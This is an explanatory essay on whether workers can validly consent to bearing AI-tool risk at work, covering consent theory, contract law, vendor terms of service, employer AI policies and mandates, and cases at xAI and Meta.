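# Consent to AI risk under pressure at work: whether a worker's signature validly moves the risk

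## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Consent to AI risk at work is a worker's agreement, usually by signature or click, to accept some of the risk of an AI tool her employer wants her to use. She may be blamed for the tool's mistakes, have to pay for them, or lose control over her data. Whether her agreement is valid is partly a question of contract and employment law and partly one of moral philosophy, which has a long literature on consent. Many workers have a stake in the answer. In August 2026, 32% of US employees used AI at work a few times a week or more, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a running survey of American workers. The survey does not separate people who chose to use AI from people under an AI mandate, which is an employer's requirement, either formal or imposed through targets and reviews, that staff use AI tools.

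In an imaginary case, a benefits analyst must use an approved AI agent every week. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as looking up records and sending messages.) She has clicked a box beside a statement that she alone is responsible for accuracy. The agent then sends out wrong figures that cost a client $120,000.

Someone will lose $120,000, and if nobody acts, it will be the client. The employer will want to argue that the analyst is an adult who had the sentence in front of her and clicked the box to agree. The analyst can reply that she did not choose the tool, could not easily refuse it, and may never have learned how often it gets figures wrong. These accounts could both be true, so her agreement settles less than it seems to. Who finally pays depends on rules that differ by kind of loss, and for some losses her click makes no difference.

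### The parties and the risks

Four parties have something at stake. The vendor built or sold the agent. The employer approved it, required it and asked for the click. The worker used it. Outsiders, here the client, may be harmed when it fails. Only the worker and the employer are parties to the statement in the box. The client and the vendor agreed to nothing in it, although the word "solely" reads as if it released the vendor too. Risk allocation means settling in advance who bears a loss if it occurs. Here, that has to be settled between client and employer, between employer and vendor, and between employer and worker. A sentence that settles the last of these may leave the other two unchanged.

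A worker may also have to accept different kinds of risk. The most familiar is blame, which can mean a bad review, a warning, dismissal, or trouble with a professional body. Elizabeth Bloch, an employment lawyer in Louisiana, told the Associated Press that AI legal research tools tend to make things up (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026, *‘I don’t need help’*). She worries that lawyers who were already poor at research will use them badly and that judges will sanction them for false citations. In her example, the judge penalizes the lawyer who filed the document, regardless of who built the software.

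Financial liability is a separate risk. An employer may discipline the analyst for the error without making her pay for it, and $120,000 is more than many analysts earn in a year. Workers may also lose control over their personal data or likeness, as when an employer records their activity or uses their voice or face to build something. Some workers already avoid AI over such concerns. O'Brien and Sanders report on a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 employed adults, in which about four in ten of those who had AI available but did not use it cited ethical opposition, worry about data privacy or doubt that it would help. The last risk is harm to health, from the strain of keeping up with software that sets the pace or from injury where AI controls machinery.

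### What consent does, and when it works

Consent changes what people may do to each other. In *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd found this close to magic, because a person can remove a barrier to someone else's action, or put up a new one, by an act of will or a mere nod. In *The Logic of Consent*, her review of Peter Westen's book of the same name, consent turns a trespass into a dinner party, for example, and the commercial use of a name and likeness into a biography. The guest walks through the door either way, but does no wrong if the host has consented.

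That is consent as permission, which a worker gives when she lets her employer record her voice. The analyst's box is instead a statement that she is responsible if something goes wrong, and it doesn't permit anyone to do anything to her. This is closer to a promise than to a permission, and a person can give one without the other. A patient who agrees to an operation permits the surgeon to cut, but doesn't thereby agree to take responsibility if the surgeon is careless. Similarly, a worker who agrees to use an AI tool has not, just by doing so, agreed to take responsibility for its errors. Employers' statements can blur the two, so it is worth asking whether a given statement is meant to obtain permission or a promise to take responsibility.

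Consent has to meet conditions to do either job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, an entry mostly about medicine, treats valid consent as informed, voluntary and given by someone with the capacity to decide. It also separates specific consent from general consent, which lets another person act as they see fit, so specificity is a fourth condition.

Workers usually have the capacity to consent. The analyst is a competent adult who can follow a sentence about accuracy. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that a person must also understand what she is authorizing, in addition to being competent and choosing freely. Medical law has tried three standards for how much a patient must be told: whatever professionals customarily mention, whatever a reasonable patient would find relevant, or whatever this particular patient would find relevant. The analyst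 would have a weak case under the first standard if employers customarily mention nothing. Under the second, she has a decent argument that somebody should have told her how often the agent errs and on what sort of figures.

Ignorance does not always invalidate consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bioethicists accept consent to a drug whose side effects are unknown only because research on it is at an early stage. A new AI agent may be similar, with failures that nobody has identified yet. The comparison fails if the vendor or employer has the error logs and withholds them.

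Consent is specific to particular acts and particular people. *The Scope of Consent* gives the example of a woman who lets one person into her home. She has not let in anybody else, and she has not agreed to a kiss. The analyst's statement is very general, covering every figure the agent will ever produce, under any future version of the software, possibly including figures that go out before she sees them. Bioethicists usually disapprove of a patient giving a doctor such open-ended consent.

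Voluntariness is the hardest condition, and writers on consent disagree about how much it rules out. Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, excludes consent obtained through coercion, undue influence, exploitation or unfair bargaining advantage. If unfair bargaining advantage defeats consent, the consent in a large share of ordinary employment contracts looks doubtful. Many philosophers use a narrower test of coercion, which they define as a threat to leave someone seriously worse off than she is or should be. On that test, whether a worker who needs her job has been coerced depends largely on what "should be" means for her. Simmons adds that the content of an agreement also matters, since most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to commit a crime or become a slave, however freely a person made it.

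*Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues, 2023) uses a more demanding test, borrowed from the one Planned Parenthood, the American reproductive health organization, uses for sexual consent. Consent must meet five conditions: it must be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. In five small focus groups and one interview, the researchers asked 15 people from ten organizations to imagine an app called Amellio, which would collect data from a work device and a wearable sensor and report on the worker's wellbeing. Use of the app was voluntary, but managers encouraged it. Participants described power relations that made it hard for a worker to refuse, and they wanted changes to the technology and to workplace policy, beyond a better consent form. With 15 participants and an invented app, the study can't establish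 how common the problem is, but it does show how people can doubt that they could refuse a tool that is officially optional.

Reversibility is a useful further requirement where the risk is ongoing, as it is with data collection. Enthusiasm is harder to defend as a requirement at work, because hardly anyone signs an expenses policy enthusiastically, yet the policy still binds them. A more modest standard will do for the workplace, where consent is meaningful if it is voluntary, informed and specific enough to change what the parties owe each other.

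How much is "enough" has to vary with the stakes, as it already does between commerce and medicine. A car dealer need not disclose everything relevant or check that the buyer has understood it. The buyer cannot take back her agreement once the sale is done, while a patient can usually withdraw from an invasive treatment after agreeing to it. A job is a bargain for money, like the car sale, but it lasts for years and the worker depends on it, which makes her position more like the patient's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the need for robust consent in medicine grows with the risk, the impact of the decision, and how conflicted and unsupervised the practitioner is. An employer plainly has a conflict of interest when it asks a worker to take over a loss that might otherwise be its own. That seems a good reason to require more than the commercial minimum when the loss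 could be $120,000, but not to require a medical-style consent procedure before telling staff to check their arithmetic.

### Validity, formation and enforceability

People who argue about a case like the analyst's tend to treat three separate questions as one: whether her consent was morally valid, whether she and her employer formed a contract, and whether a court would enforce its terms.

Under the conditions above, moral validity depends on the worker's circumstances and what she understood, whereas contract formation depends much more on outward behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law* (2021) draws on the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, which defines acceptance as a "manifestation of assent" to the terms of an offer. Acceptance therefore depends on what she appeared to agree to. The entry points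 out that courts find contracts even when people select "I agree" on a software licence without reading it. The common law also requires consideration, which morality does not. Consideration means that each side gives its promise or performance in exchange for the other's. A promise to collect a friend from the airport may be morally binding, but it is ordinarily not a contract if the friend gives nothing in return.

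Once a contract has been formed, a court may still refuse to enforce one of its terms, for instance under the doctrine of unconscionability, which lets courts refuse unfair terms. The American Law Institute's *Consumer Contracts*, a more recent restatement of the law on standard-form deals between businesses and consumers, covers how a consumer adopts standard terms in one section and unconscionability in a later one. McCoy (2025), who traces the drafting of that restatement, finds that the final text generally lets fine print bind consumers who never suspected it was there, but extends the unconscionability defence to every term. The restatement does not govern employment, but the same two steps apply to an employment contract.

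Keeping the questions apart guards against two bad arguments. The first is that the worker owes the money because she clicked. This moves straight from formation to enforcement, and it assumes that the statement was a contract term, when it may only have recorded that she had seen a policy. The second is that the click is void because she had no real choice. This infers a legal result from a moral defect, but such a defect often has no legal effect because the law's doctrines about pressure are narrower. The chief one is duress, which applies where a wrongful threat leaves a person no reasonable alternative to agreeing. A worker can have a just complaint about how her employer got her agreement but no legal remedy for it, and she can also have agreed freely to a term that no court will enforce.

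### What refusal can cost

How free a worker is to refuse depends a good deal on how easily her employer can dismiss her. The default rule in the United States is at-will employment. *The employment-at-will doctrine* (Muhl, 2001) explains that, without a written contract, an employer can generally fire a worker for a good reason, a bad reason or no reason at all. The National Conference of State Legislatures lists the three main exceptions courts have made: public policy (an employer may not, for example, fire someone for refusing to break the law), an implied contract, and an implied duty of good faith. An analyst who declines to click a statement about accuracy does not clearly fall under any of them.

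At-will employment also lets the employer in the example dismiss the analyst over the $120,000 error, whether or not she clicked to accept responsibility for it. The employer therefore hardly needs her consent to put the risk of blame and discipline on her. Her consent matters more when the employer wants her money or her data.

Not every American worker is in her position. Union agreements usually allow dismissal only for cause, such as misconduct, poor performance or economic necessity. According to NCSL, companies typically negotiate individual contracts only with senior staff. Employment is at-will by default in 49 of the 50 states, according to *The State of Employment Law*, a series by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg on differences between the states. The exception is Montana, where an employer needs good cause to dismiss anyone who has completed a probationary period.

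Britain, by contrast, gives employees a statutory right not to be unfairly dismissed, though new employees have to wait for most of it. The government's guidance, *Unfair dismissal rights*, says that from 1 January 2027 the qualifying period for an ordinary claim will fall from two years to six months, and the cap on compensatory awards will be removed. Forbes Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) reports that ministers have already made the regulations that fix the date. If an employer in Leeds dismissed an analyst in November 2026, ten months into her job, for refusing to use the AI agent, she would have no ordinary claim. If it dismissed her in February 2027 instead, she could bring one. She might still lose, since a tribunal could decide that using the approved tool was a reasonable instruction, but her employer would have to defend its reasons.

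## What workers are asked to sign or click

The analyst could lose her job if she refuses to click. It is less obvious what she gives up by clicking, because the sentence beside her checkbox is the last in a series of documents. The vendor disclaims accuracy and limits its own liability in its terms of service. The employer accepts those terms when it buys the tool, then writes an AI policy that requires staff to check the tool's output. The analyst may see only that policy, or only the line from it beside the checkbox.

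### Vendors' terms for consumers

AI companies write separate terms for consumers and businesses, but the consumer terms still matter at work because some employees use personal accounts to do their jobs. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT as they stood in November 2025. Two people reviewed each service's terms using a list of 59 questions, and an adjudicator settled their disagreements. All six companies declined to promise accuracy, even to paying users, and made the user responsible for the service's outputs. Pandit and colleagues object that users can't really carry out that responsibility because they get no control over the model and no information about how it works. However, they judged the terms against EU consumer law and did not examine business terms.

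OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individual users outside Europe. Under these terms, a person uses ChatGPT's output at her "sole risk" and must check it for accuracy before using or sharing it. OpenAI limits its total liability to $100 or the amount she paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are similar, with a limit of $100 or six months' payments. They also make the user responsible for every action Claude takes on her behalf in other software.

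Microsoft (2025) went further and described its consumer Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only". The company has since confirmed that this wording needs updating, according to ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms*. Office Watch pointed out that the wording never covered every Copilot user. Microsoft's consumer terms do not apply to Microsoft 365 Copilot, a separate service, unless a particular app states that they do. The "entertainment" description therefore probably does not apply where an employer has bought Microsoft 365 Copilot for its staff.

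The three companies differ most over indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses. Anthropic and Microsoft both ask individual users for one. If someone sues either company because of what a user did with its tool, the user has promised to cover the company's losses and legal fees. OpenAI asks only businesses and organizations for this promise. An employee who does her work on a personal Claude account may therefore take on a larger financial risk than any in her employer's policy, and she would owe the money to a company her employer may have no contract with. If an employee signs up with her work email address, OpenAI and Anthropic may also place the account under her employer's control, which may let the employer's administrator read what she typed.

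### Vendors' terms for businesses

When an employer buys an AI tool for its staff, the business terms apply, and the worker is not a party to them. OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement makes the customer "solely responsible" for all use of outputs and for judging whether they are accurate. OpenAI promises that the service will broadly match its documentation, but not that its answers will be right. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* likewise leave the customer to decide when a human should review an output, and disclaim any warranty that outputs are "accurate, complete or error-free".

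Anthropic also requires the customer to warn its users not to rely on factual claims without checking them independently. "Users" means the customer's own customers and end users, which seems to include employees. So an employer that warns workers in its policy that AI makes things up may be meeting an obligation to its vendor as well as giving advice. A comparable OpenAI clause about data requires the customer to obtain any consents from end users that administrators need to manage accounts.

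Both companies promise to indemnify business customers against claims that the tool's output infringes somebody's intellectual property, a substantial protection that consumers usually do not get. A law firm's note from early 2024, JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*, explained that customers of free versions generally get no such cover. Anthropic extends its promise to the customer's "personnel", so it might protect an employee sued by a publisher over a copied passage.

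The exceptions depend partly on what employees do. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated in November, give the indemnity to customers of ChatGPT Enterprise and of the API, the interface through which other software uses OpenAI's models. OpenAI withdraws it if the customer or its end users should have known that the output was likely to infringe or ignored the citation and filtering features, or if someone modified the output. Read literally, the terms mean that an employee who rewrites a draft, as a careful employer would want, could lose her employer the protection.

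None of this helps with the analyst's wrong figures, because the client's $120,000 complaint is about accuracy and not about copying. Suppose the employer did manage to show that the vendor had broken the contract. Both companies exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, and both cap most claims at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the employer had paid $30,000, it could ordinarily recover no more than that. (OpenAI lifts its cap for gross negligence and willful misconduct.)

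The client might sue the vendor instead. OpenAI's business customers promise to indemnify it against outsiders' claims related to their content, which includes outputs, so the employer might have to pay for OpenAI's defence as well as its own. Anthropic asks its business customers for a narrower promise, covering claims about their inputs and about uses that break its rules.

Between the vendor and the employer, the employer carries nearly all of the accuracy risk before it asks the analyst to click anything. It accepted that risk as a business that could negotiate, compare vendors or buy insurance.

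### The duty to check

The employer's next step depends on its AI policy. Templates from law firms, regulators and business groups show what employers' advisers recommend, but not how many employers follow them.

Nearly all of these documents require workers to check AI output. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Driven Tools in the Workplace Policy (with Acknowledgment)*, a 2023 template by O'Keefe, Young and Morris, three lawyers at Proskauer Rose, requires staff to "carefully review output for errors" and report any they find. AAIM Employers' Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance, Responsible Use, and Employment Decision-Making*, a 2026 sample policy, requires a qualified person to verify every output before anyone relies on it or sends it out. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Responsible AI Usage Policy for [Organization Name]* forbids staff to publish or send anything written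 entirely by AI until a human has worked on it or reviewed it.

The duty also appears in training. All federal employees of the US Department of Commerce must take its introductory AI course, *AI at Work* (2026), which tells them, "You are responsible for the final result." The course says they should look up names, dates and facts on other websites and approve "every single thing the AI produces" before anyone uses it. It ends by reminding them that "it is your name on the line, not the computer's".

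A duty to check is reasonable in itself. The analyst would also have had to check figures from a spreadsheet or a junior colleague, and she is better placed than the vendor to notice that a client's premium looks wrong. But checking takes time, and an employer with an AI mandate usually wants the tool to save time. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote their template to limit AI use. Under it, staff may use AI only where it helps with their work, and it includes a warning that AI tools "should never be relied upon for important inquiries". An employer that pasted this into its handbook in 2023 and introduced a weekly AI target in 2026 would be giving the analyst instructions that are hard to follow together, since a client's benefits figures are surely important.

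The Illinois Attorney Registration and Disciplinary Commission (ARDC), which regulates lawyers in that state, addresses the burden of checking AI output more openly in its model policy for a fictional law firm called ACME. The policy requires staff to review all AI output meticulously, but lets the managing partner grant exceptions where this review would defeat the purpose of the tool, such as a search through a dataset too large for people to validate. If the firm cannot reasonably take full professional responsibility for the result, it must get the client's informed written consent.

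The model policy has the firm seek consent from the client, who will suffer if the unchecked output is wrong, before the work goes ahead. It has no matching step for the employee who runs the search, although it provides that "ultimate responsibility" for the accuracy of final work "rests solely with" the staff member who used the tool. The exception lifts the employee's duty to review, but its wording does not lift that sole responsibility. The drafters may not have intended this result, and a sensible partner would not blame an associate for failing to read two million documents. Still, an employer that borrows the sentence would do well to add that the exception covers both the duty and the responsibility.

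AI agents raise the same problem more often, because they act before anyone checks what they are doing. OpenAI's terms for agent features make the user responsible for what agents do on her behalf and for overseeing them, which includes "reviewing actions and communications". AAIM Employers' Association keeps a human accountable for an agent's actions "even where no person reviewed the individual action", but its sample policy doesn't identify that human as the employee who was using the agent. The policy also requires the company to define in advance what the agent may do, keep a log of its actions and be able to stop it. A human must confirm consequential or irreversible actions before the agent takes them.

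If the analyst's employer had adopted this policy, she would have a decent answer to the charge that she didn't check. Sending benefits figures to a client looks like a consequential action, so an agent that could do it without asking anybody was not set up as the policy requires. The analyst probably didn't set it up.

### Who is "responsible"

The templates also differ over who is responsible for a mistake. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce writes that if AI-assisted content has bad results, "we must take responsibility" and put things right. That "we" could include the organization, which might then bear the loss. AAIM refers to "humans" or "a human" in its general accountability clauses, but it specifically requires employees to ensure that AI content does not infringe anyone's intellectual property rights. Only the Illinois ARDC's model policy places responsibility "solely" on the individual,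 and the analyst's box most resembles that policy.

"Responsible" could mean that the worker must do the checking, that she will take the blame if she does not, or that she will pay. The context in these policies favours the first two meanings. O'Keefe and colleagues, the Chamber and AAIM all say that a breach can lead to discipline, up to dismissal, which at-will employers can impose anyway. AAIM adds "legal action where appropriate", the closest any of them comes to threatening a financial claim, but doesn't specify what the employer would sue for. The Commerce Department's course tells users that their name is on the line, but one of its quiz answers says that accidental copyright infringement can lead to "legal liability for the company".

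Anthropic's consumer indemnity lists liabilities, claims, damages, expenses and attorneys' fees, and names who pays and who receives the money. An employer that wanted the analyst to repay $120,000 could have been equally explicit. A sentence about being responsible for accuracy mentions no loss or payment, which is a good reason to read it as a statement about her work.

### The acknowledgment

An acknowledgment is a signed or clicked statement that the worker has received, read and understood a policy. In the three-sentence acknowledgment in O'Keefe and colleagues' template, the worker confirms that she has received, read and understood the AI policy and "will abide by it". She also confirms that "this policy is not an employment contract" and does not change her status, for instance as an at-will employee.

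The template has workers sign a document that says it is not a contract, and the drafting note to the signature line gives two reasons for this. First, the signature is evidence that the worker knew about the policy and understood it. If the employer later disciplines her for sending out unchecked figures, she will find it hard to claim that nobody told her to check. Second, the acknowledgment "helps negate any argument that the policy establishes a binding employment contract". An employer would want this because a policy contains promises by the employer as well as the worker. The template provides, for example, that the company will investigate reports of faulty output. If the company dismissed a worker without investigating her report, she could try to argue that it had broken its promise, and the company could point to the disclaimer in reply.

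The form gives the employer a record of what the worker knows, and it states that there is no contract, which is meant to keep the employer free of obligations to her. These are legitimate aims, but they make the form poorly suited to moving a loss onto the worker, because an employer would ordinarily need a contract to enforce a promise to pay. Under contract law, the weight courts give to such statements varies.

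O'Keefe and colleagues recommend a handwritten signature where possible, because an employer may struggle to prove in court that a particular person made an electronic one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce template needs no signature: "By using AI in your work, you agree to comply with this policy." A worker can decline by not using AI if its use is optional, but if her employer requires it, she accepts the policy by doing her job and can decline only by disobeying the requirement.

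### Six kinds of clause

The clauses in these documents have six different purposes, and a worker can agree to one without agreeing to the rest. The table compares the three vendors' consumer terms with the workplace texts.

| Kind of clause | What it tries to do | Vendors' consumer terms | Workplace texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Warn the user that the tool makes mistakes | Yes | Common |
| Duty to check | Make the user review output before relying on it | Yes | Common |
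| Assumption of risk | Have the user accept the danger of a loss to herself | Yes | No express example |
| Release | Stop the user from holding the other party liable | In part, through caps and exclusions | No example |
| Indemnity | Make the user cover the other party's loss | From individuals in two of the three | No example |
| Data licence | Let the other party use the user's material | Yes, with some opt-outs | No example |

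The workplace texts mostly give workers notice and a duty to check, backed by discipline. The templates from Proskauer's lawyers, AAIM and the Chamber contain no release or indemnity from the worker. Neither do the Commerce Department's course, Illinois ARDC's clauses on responsibility, or its closing provisions on matters such as training, intellectual property and periodic review. A handful of texts, most of them templates, cannot prove that such clauses are rare in practice. An employer could add one, and private employment agreements seldom become public. But there is no evidence here that they are common, so it is worth checking whether an AI policy contains one before assuming that a worker who clicked through it signed away her rights.

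Each clause would affect the analyst differently. A notice means she knew the agent could get figures wrong. A duty to check also lets her employer fault her for missing the error. An assumption of risk concerns harm to her, so it would matter if the tool had injured her or damaged her career, but it has no obvious bearing on the client's loss. A release would stop her from suing her employer over harm to herself. Only an indemnity would commit her to reimbursing the employer for the $120,000, and a box that makes her "responsible for accuracy" is very different from such a commitment.

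Data licences differ mainly between consumer and business accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic may train their models on what a consumer types unless the consumer opts out. Even after an opt-out, Anthropic may train on conversations that the user has rated or that it has flagged for safety review. For business accounts, Anthropic may not train on customers' content, and OpenAI will not do so unless the customer explicitly agrees. The customer is the employer, so these terms protect a worker only as long as her employer does not agree to training.

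Under AAIM Employers' Association's wording, the company reserves the right to monitor AI use on its systems and audit the output. This notifies workers of monitoring, but it does not ask them to license their voice or face for building a product, as xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, has asked its staff to do.

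## How much choice workers have over AI

The analyst's statement came with a tool that her employer required, so she would probably have had to refuse the tool to avoid the statement. There is much more evidence on the pressure to use AI tools than on the pressure to sign the forms that come with them. The evidence on tools is still relevant to the forms, because a worker who cannot turn down a tool has little chance of turning down its terms.

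### AI mandates

Some American employers make staff attend AI training. Others require staff to use a quota of tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure use, or to log a certain amount of time on AI platforms. The Washington Post described these requirements in a November 2026 article quoted in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026). The consulting firm Accenture has told senior staff that they must show "regular adoption" of AI tools to be promoted, according to Radical Compliance's *The Many Risks of Mandating Employee AI Usage* (2026). Amazon has also set a usage target.

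At least one employer, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, has fired engineers for not setting up AI coding tools. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said on a podcast in August 2025 that he had given engineers until the end of the week to do so, and then fired some who had no good reason for missing the deadline. He had not yet asked them to use the tools every day, and some of them may have been slow rather than opposed. Even so, other engineers could learn from his account that they might be fired for openly refusing.

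The best evidence on how a mandate changes behaviour comes from a large medical-device company that told roughly 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant, or nine or ten every working day. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, found that many more employees tried the assistant after the rule took effect, but their query counts bunched at 200, and 31% of the queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work.

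The company then revised its incentives and lowered the target to 100 at different times in different branches, which let the researchers estimate the effect. Queries fell by 30%, and about 90% of the drop came from repeated or off-task queries. The change in other, work-related queries was small and statistically insignificant. Sales employees' monthly sales rose by 7%, so the higher target had apparently been wasting some of their time.

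This evidence comes from one company, and some of the repeats may have been innocent, since people often ask again after a poor answer. But an employee who types the same question twice to reach 200 has complied with the mandate without accepting the tool, even though her usage log makes her look keen. The analyst's employer could produce her log to show that she had adopted its agent willingly, but the log would look much the same if she had been padding it.

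A usage target also increases the amount of output that workers have to check. If the analyst had to make 200 genuine queries a month and spent five minutes checking each answer, she would spend nearly 17 hours a month on checking. An employer that sets her target and also makes her responsible for accuracy is deciding how often she risks making an expensive mistake.

Arvind Karunakaran, a management researcher at Stanford, told the Post that employers should encourage workers to experiment with AI and share what they learn, instead of setting token quotas. A report he co-authored found that mandates may raise productivity in the short term, but that employees later tend to feel devalued and disengaged.

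Workers can also lose their supervisors' trust by using AI as instructed. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments by a team at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. The supervisors knew whether the employee had used AI, but did not judge the quality of the work. Employees had a 68% chance of earning their trust without AI and a 24% chance with it. Tangermann reports that this loss of trust occurs even in workplaces that encourage AI. He also describes a chief executive who banned AI-written internal messages after receiving too many of them. A worker whose employer sets a target for AI use and whose manager dislikes AI could get into trouble whether or not they use it.

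### Layoffs among workers who rarely use AI

James and Pendell's *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* reports Gallup's finding that tech workers who used AI less than monthly were three times as likely to have lost their jobs in a layoff as those who used it at least monthly. The pattern was weaker in other industries. According to the Spokesman-Review's *Tech workers who don’t embrace AI face triple the layoff risk*, Gallup surveyed more than 23,000 US workers in February 2026, 660 of whom were unemployed because of a layoff. Its statistical model put the probability of a layoff at about 18% for tech workers who seldom used AI and 6% for the rest.

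This is a correlation, which doesn't show that anyone lost a job for avoiding AI. Gallup found that the general link between AI use and layoffs held after accounting for age, education, industry and time since the layoff. But James and Pendell acknowledge that skills, type of role or other factors they did not measure may explain the gap. For example, if a software company closed an office-support team that had little use for AI, its layoffs would fit the pattern even if no manager had checked anyone's AI use. The sample of laid-off tech workers is also small. James and Pendell say that 13% of the 660 laid-off workers came from the technology industry, which would be about 86 people if that percentage is close to the raw share.

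Jim Harter, Gallup's chief scientist for workplace management, told The Spokesman-Review that the role of AI in layoff decisions is still an open question. Frequent users may get more done, or employers may be watching how often people prompt a chatbot. He thought such monitoring would be a mistake because it would encourage staff to overuse the tools.

Only 1% of the laid-off workers gave AI or automation as the main reason they lost their jobs. That doesn't rule out low AI use as a cause, because an employer that cut the people who used AI least might have told them only that it was restructuring. The link between low AI use and layoffs can put pressure on workers whether or not it is causal. A software tester who reads that people like her face triple the risk of being laid off has a reason to accept whatever terms come with the tool, even if her own employer has never threatened her.

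### Influence over new technology

Gallup, the nonprofit Jobs for the Future and other partners surveyed more than 18,000 working adults for the first American Job Quality Study. According to Gallup's *Employees With Influence on Tech Adoption Are More Satisfied*, 12% said they had a lot of influence over which new technologies their workplace adopted, and 25% said they had some. But 29% thought they and their coworkers should have a lot of influence, and 42% thought they should have some.

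Gallup found that 55% of employees had less influence over technology than they thought they should. This shortfall was more common for pay (69%) and less common for working conditions (48%). Among employees whose employers or clients used technology to monitor them "a lot", 61% wanted more say over technology than they had, compared with 45% of those who were not monitored. Seventeen percent of all employees did not know whether technology was monitoring their performance, so they could hardly have given informed consent to it.

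These figures cover all new technology, not only AI. JFF asked about AI directly in a separate survey of 3,020 people in late 2025. In JFF's *Worker Anxiety Over AI Is Growing* (2026), 56% of workers said their employers had not consulted them about how AI tools are used in their work. The share who said they had the training and resources they needed to use AI in their jobs fell to 36%, from 45% a year earlier.

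Workers can consent to using a tool even if they had no influence over which one was chosen. Employers choose the payroll software and the brand of forklift, and few people think each employee must agree. The complaint about lack of influence is stronger when an employer picks the tool without consulting the people who will use it, then asks them to accept responsibility for its errors. If the analyst had no part in choosing the agent, she had no chance to reject it as inaccurate.

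How easily a worker can refuse also depends on what other jobs she could get. *A majority of Americans have low-quality jobs* (Peck, 2026) reports that 41% of employed adults had a job that met Gallup's minimum standards on matters such as pay, safety and scheduling, based on the second edition of the Job Quality Study, which surveyed 17,874 of them between January and March 2026. Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026) found that 52% of employees who used AI at least weekly had a quality job, compared with 32% of those who never used it. Frequent AI users therefore tend to have more to lose by refusing, although some will also have the savings or qualifications to leave. Peck adds that unemployment and layoffs are low but hiring has slowed, so anyone who loses a job may struggle to find another.

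### Faces and voices at xAI

xAI asked its staff for something more personal than a promise to check figures. MediaPost's *Musk Reportedly Used Employees' Biometric Data To Train xAI Companion* summarizes a November 2025 report in The Wall Street Journal. At a staff meeting that April, a company lawyer told employees that xAI was developing avatars for users of Grok to talk to. To train them to look and act human, it would need biometric data from employees. Most of the employees who provided data were AI tutors, whose job is to help train the model behind Grok. They reportedly signed a form that let xAI reproduce their likenesses and distribute them anywhere in the world, with no end date. The form described the licence as "sub-licensable" and "royalty-free".

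Under that wording, if a tutor left xAI a month later, the company could keep using her face and voice and let other companies use them, without owing her royalties.

Press reports differ on how optional it was for xAI staff to provide data. In July 2025 Business Insider reported that some staff had opted out. According to the Journal's November report, several employees asked whether they could take back their decision, and the project leader told them to contact the people listed on a slide. A week later xAI told its tutors that it expected them to "actively participate in gathering or providing data". Gizmodo quotes the notice as calling such data "a job requirement to advance xAI's mission". xAI denies having forced anyone, according to the headline of Particle.news' *xAI Forced Staff to Surrender Biometric Data to Train ‘Ani’*.

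xAI may have called the data a job requirement and some tutors may still have opted out. They may have declined before the notice came, or xAI may have let them decline anyway. MediaPost does not mention anyone who lost a job for declining. But a tutor who read the notice could not have known how strictly xAI would apply it, and she would have been sensible to assume that she might lose her job if she refused.

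Tutors supply training data for a living, so asking them for more of it is less strange than it would be at a benefits firm. Still, a person who takes a job correcting a chatbot's answers has not obviously agreed to let xAI use her face. She also couldn't have known in April what the avatars would be like. In July xAI released Ani, a sexualized companion with instructions to undress and be explicit. Employees who had given their data were reportedly put off, according to Gizmodo. A tutor who had expected a polite assistant had consented to much less than the licence allowed xAI to do, and she had no clear way to withdraw.

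### Keystrokes at Meta

Meta did not give its US staff a choice at first. In April 2026 they could not opt out when the company captured their keystrokes to train AI. Employees then organized a petition, which won pauses in the capture and a way to request an exemption. (European law puts limits on employee consent that American law mostly lacks.)

These were real gains. The pauses were worth having because what a person types at work can include a message to her doctor or a complaint about her manager. The right to request an exemption is weaker than a right to opt out, because Meta decides whether to grant it and learns who asked. The petition also shows that workers acting together can change an employer's terms when none of them could alone. At xAI, by contrast, the employees who asked about withdrawing got a list of contacts.

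### Why workers may not ask

Some workers will not risk asking for an exemption. Chowdhary and colleagues heard several reasons why in their focus groups on Amellio, the invented wellbeing app. The 15 participants worked in the United States, Britain, Canada and India, and included designers, software developers, researchers and someone with experience as a union organizer. In sessions of about 90 minutes, the researchers introduced their five-part test of consent, showed participants a consent screen for the app, and asked for views on three possible improvements: a better screen, a conversation with a manager and one of the app's developers, and a government policy on employees' health data.

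The conversation is the closest of these to Meta's exemption requests, and it worried participants. One said that attending would be like "outing yourself as someone with concerns". Another, who is autistic, had concerns about the app but would not raise them, because that could reveal the diagnosis to a manager. Others feared disappointing their managers or damaging the relationship. One participant expected a warehouse worker who declined a tracking wristband to be told, "well, then you won't work here".

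Participants thought the better screen was an improvement, mainly because it let workers choose which data to share, but one still felt it assumed she would say yes. Some AI developers doubted that the app could work if users withheld part of their data. Under other parts of the test, one participant objected to ticking boxes before the screen had explained how the app would analyse the data, and another said that services rarely offer a clear way to revise consent after first agreeing.

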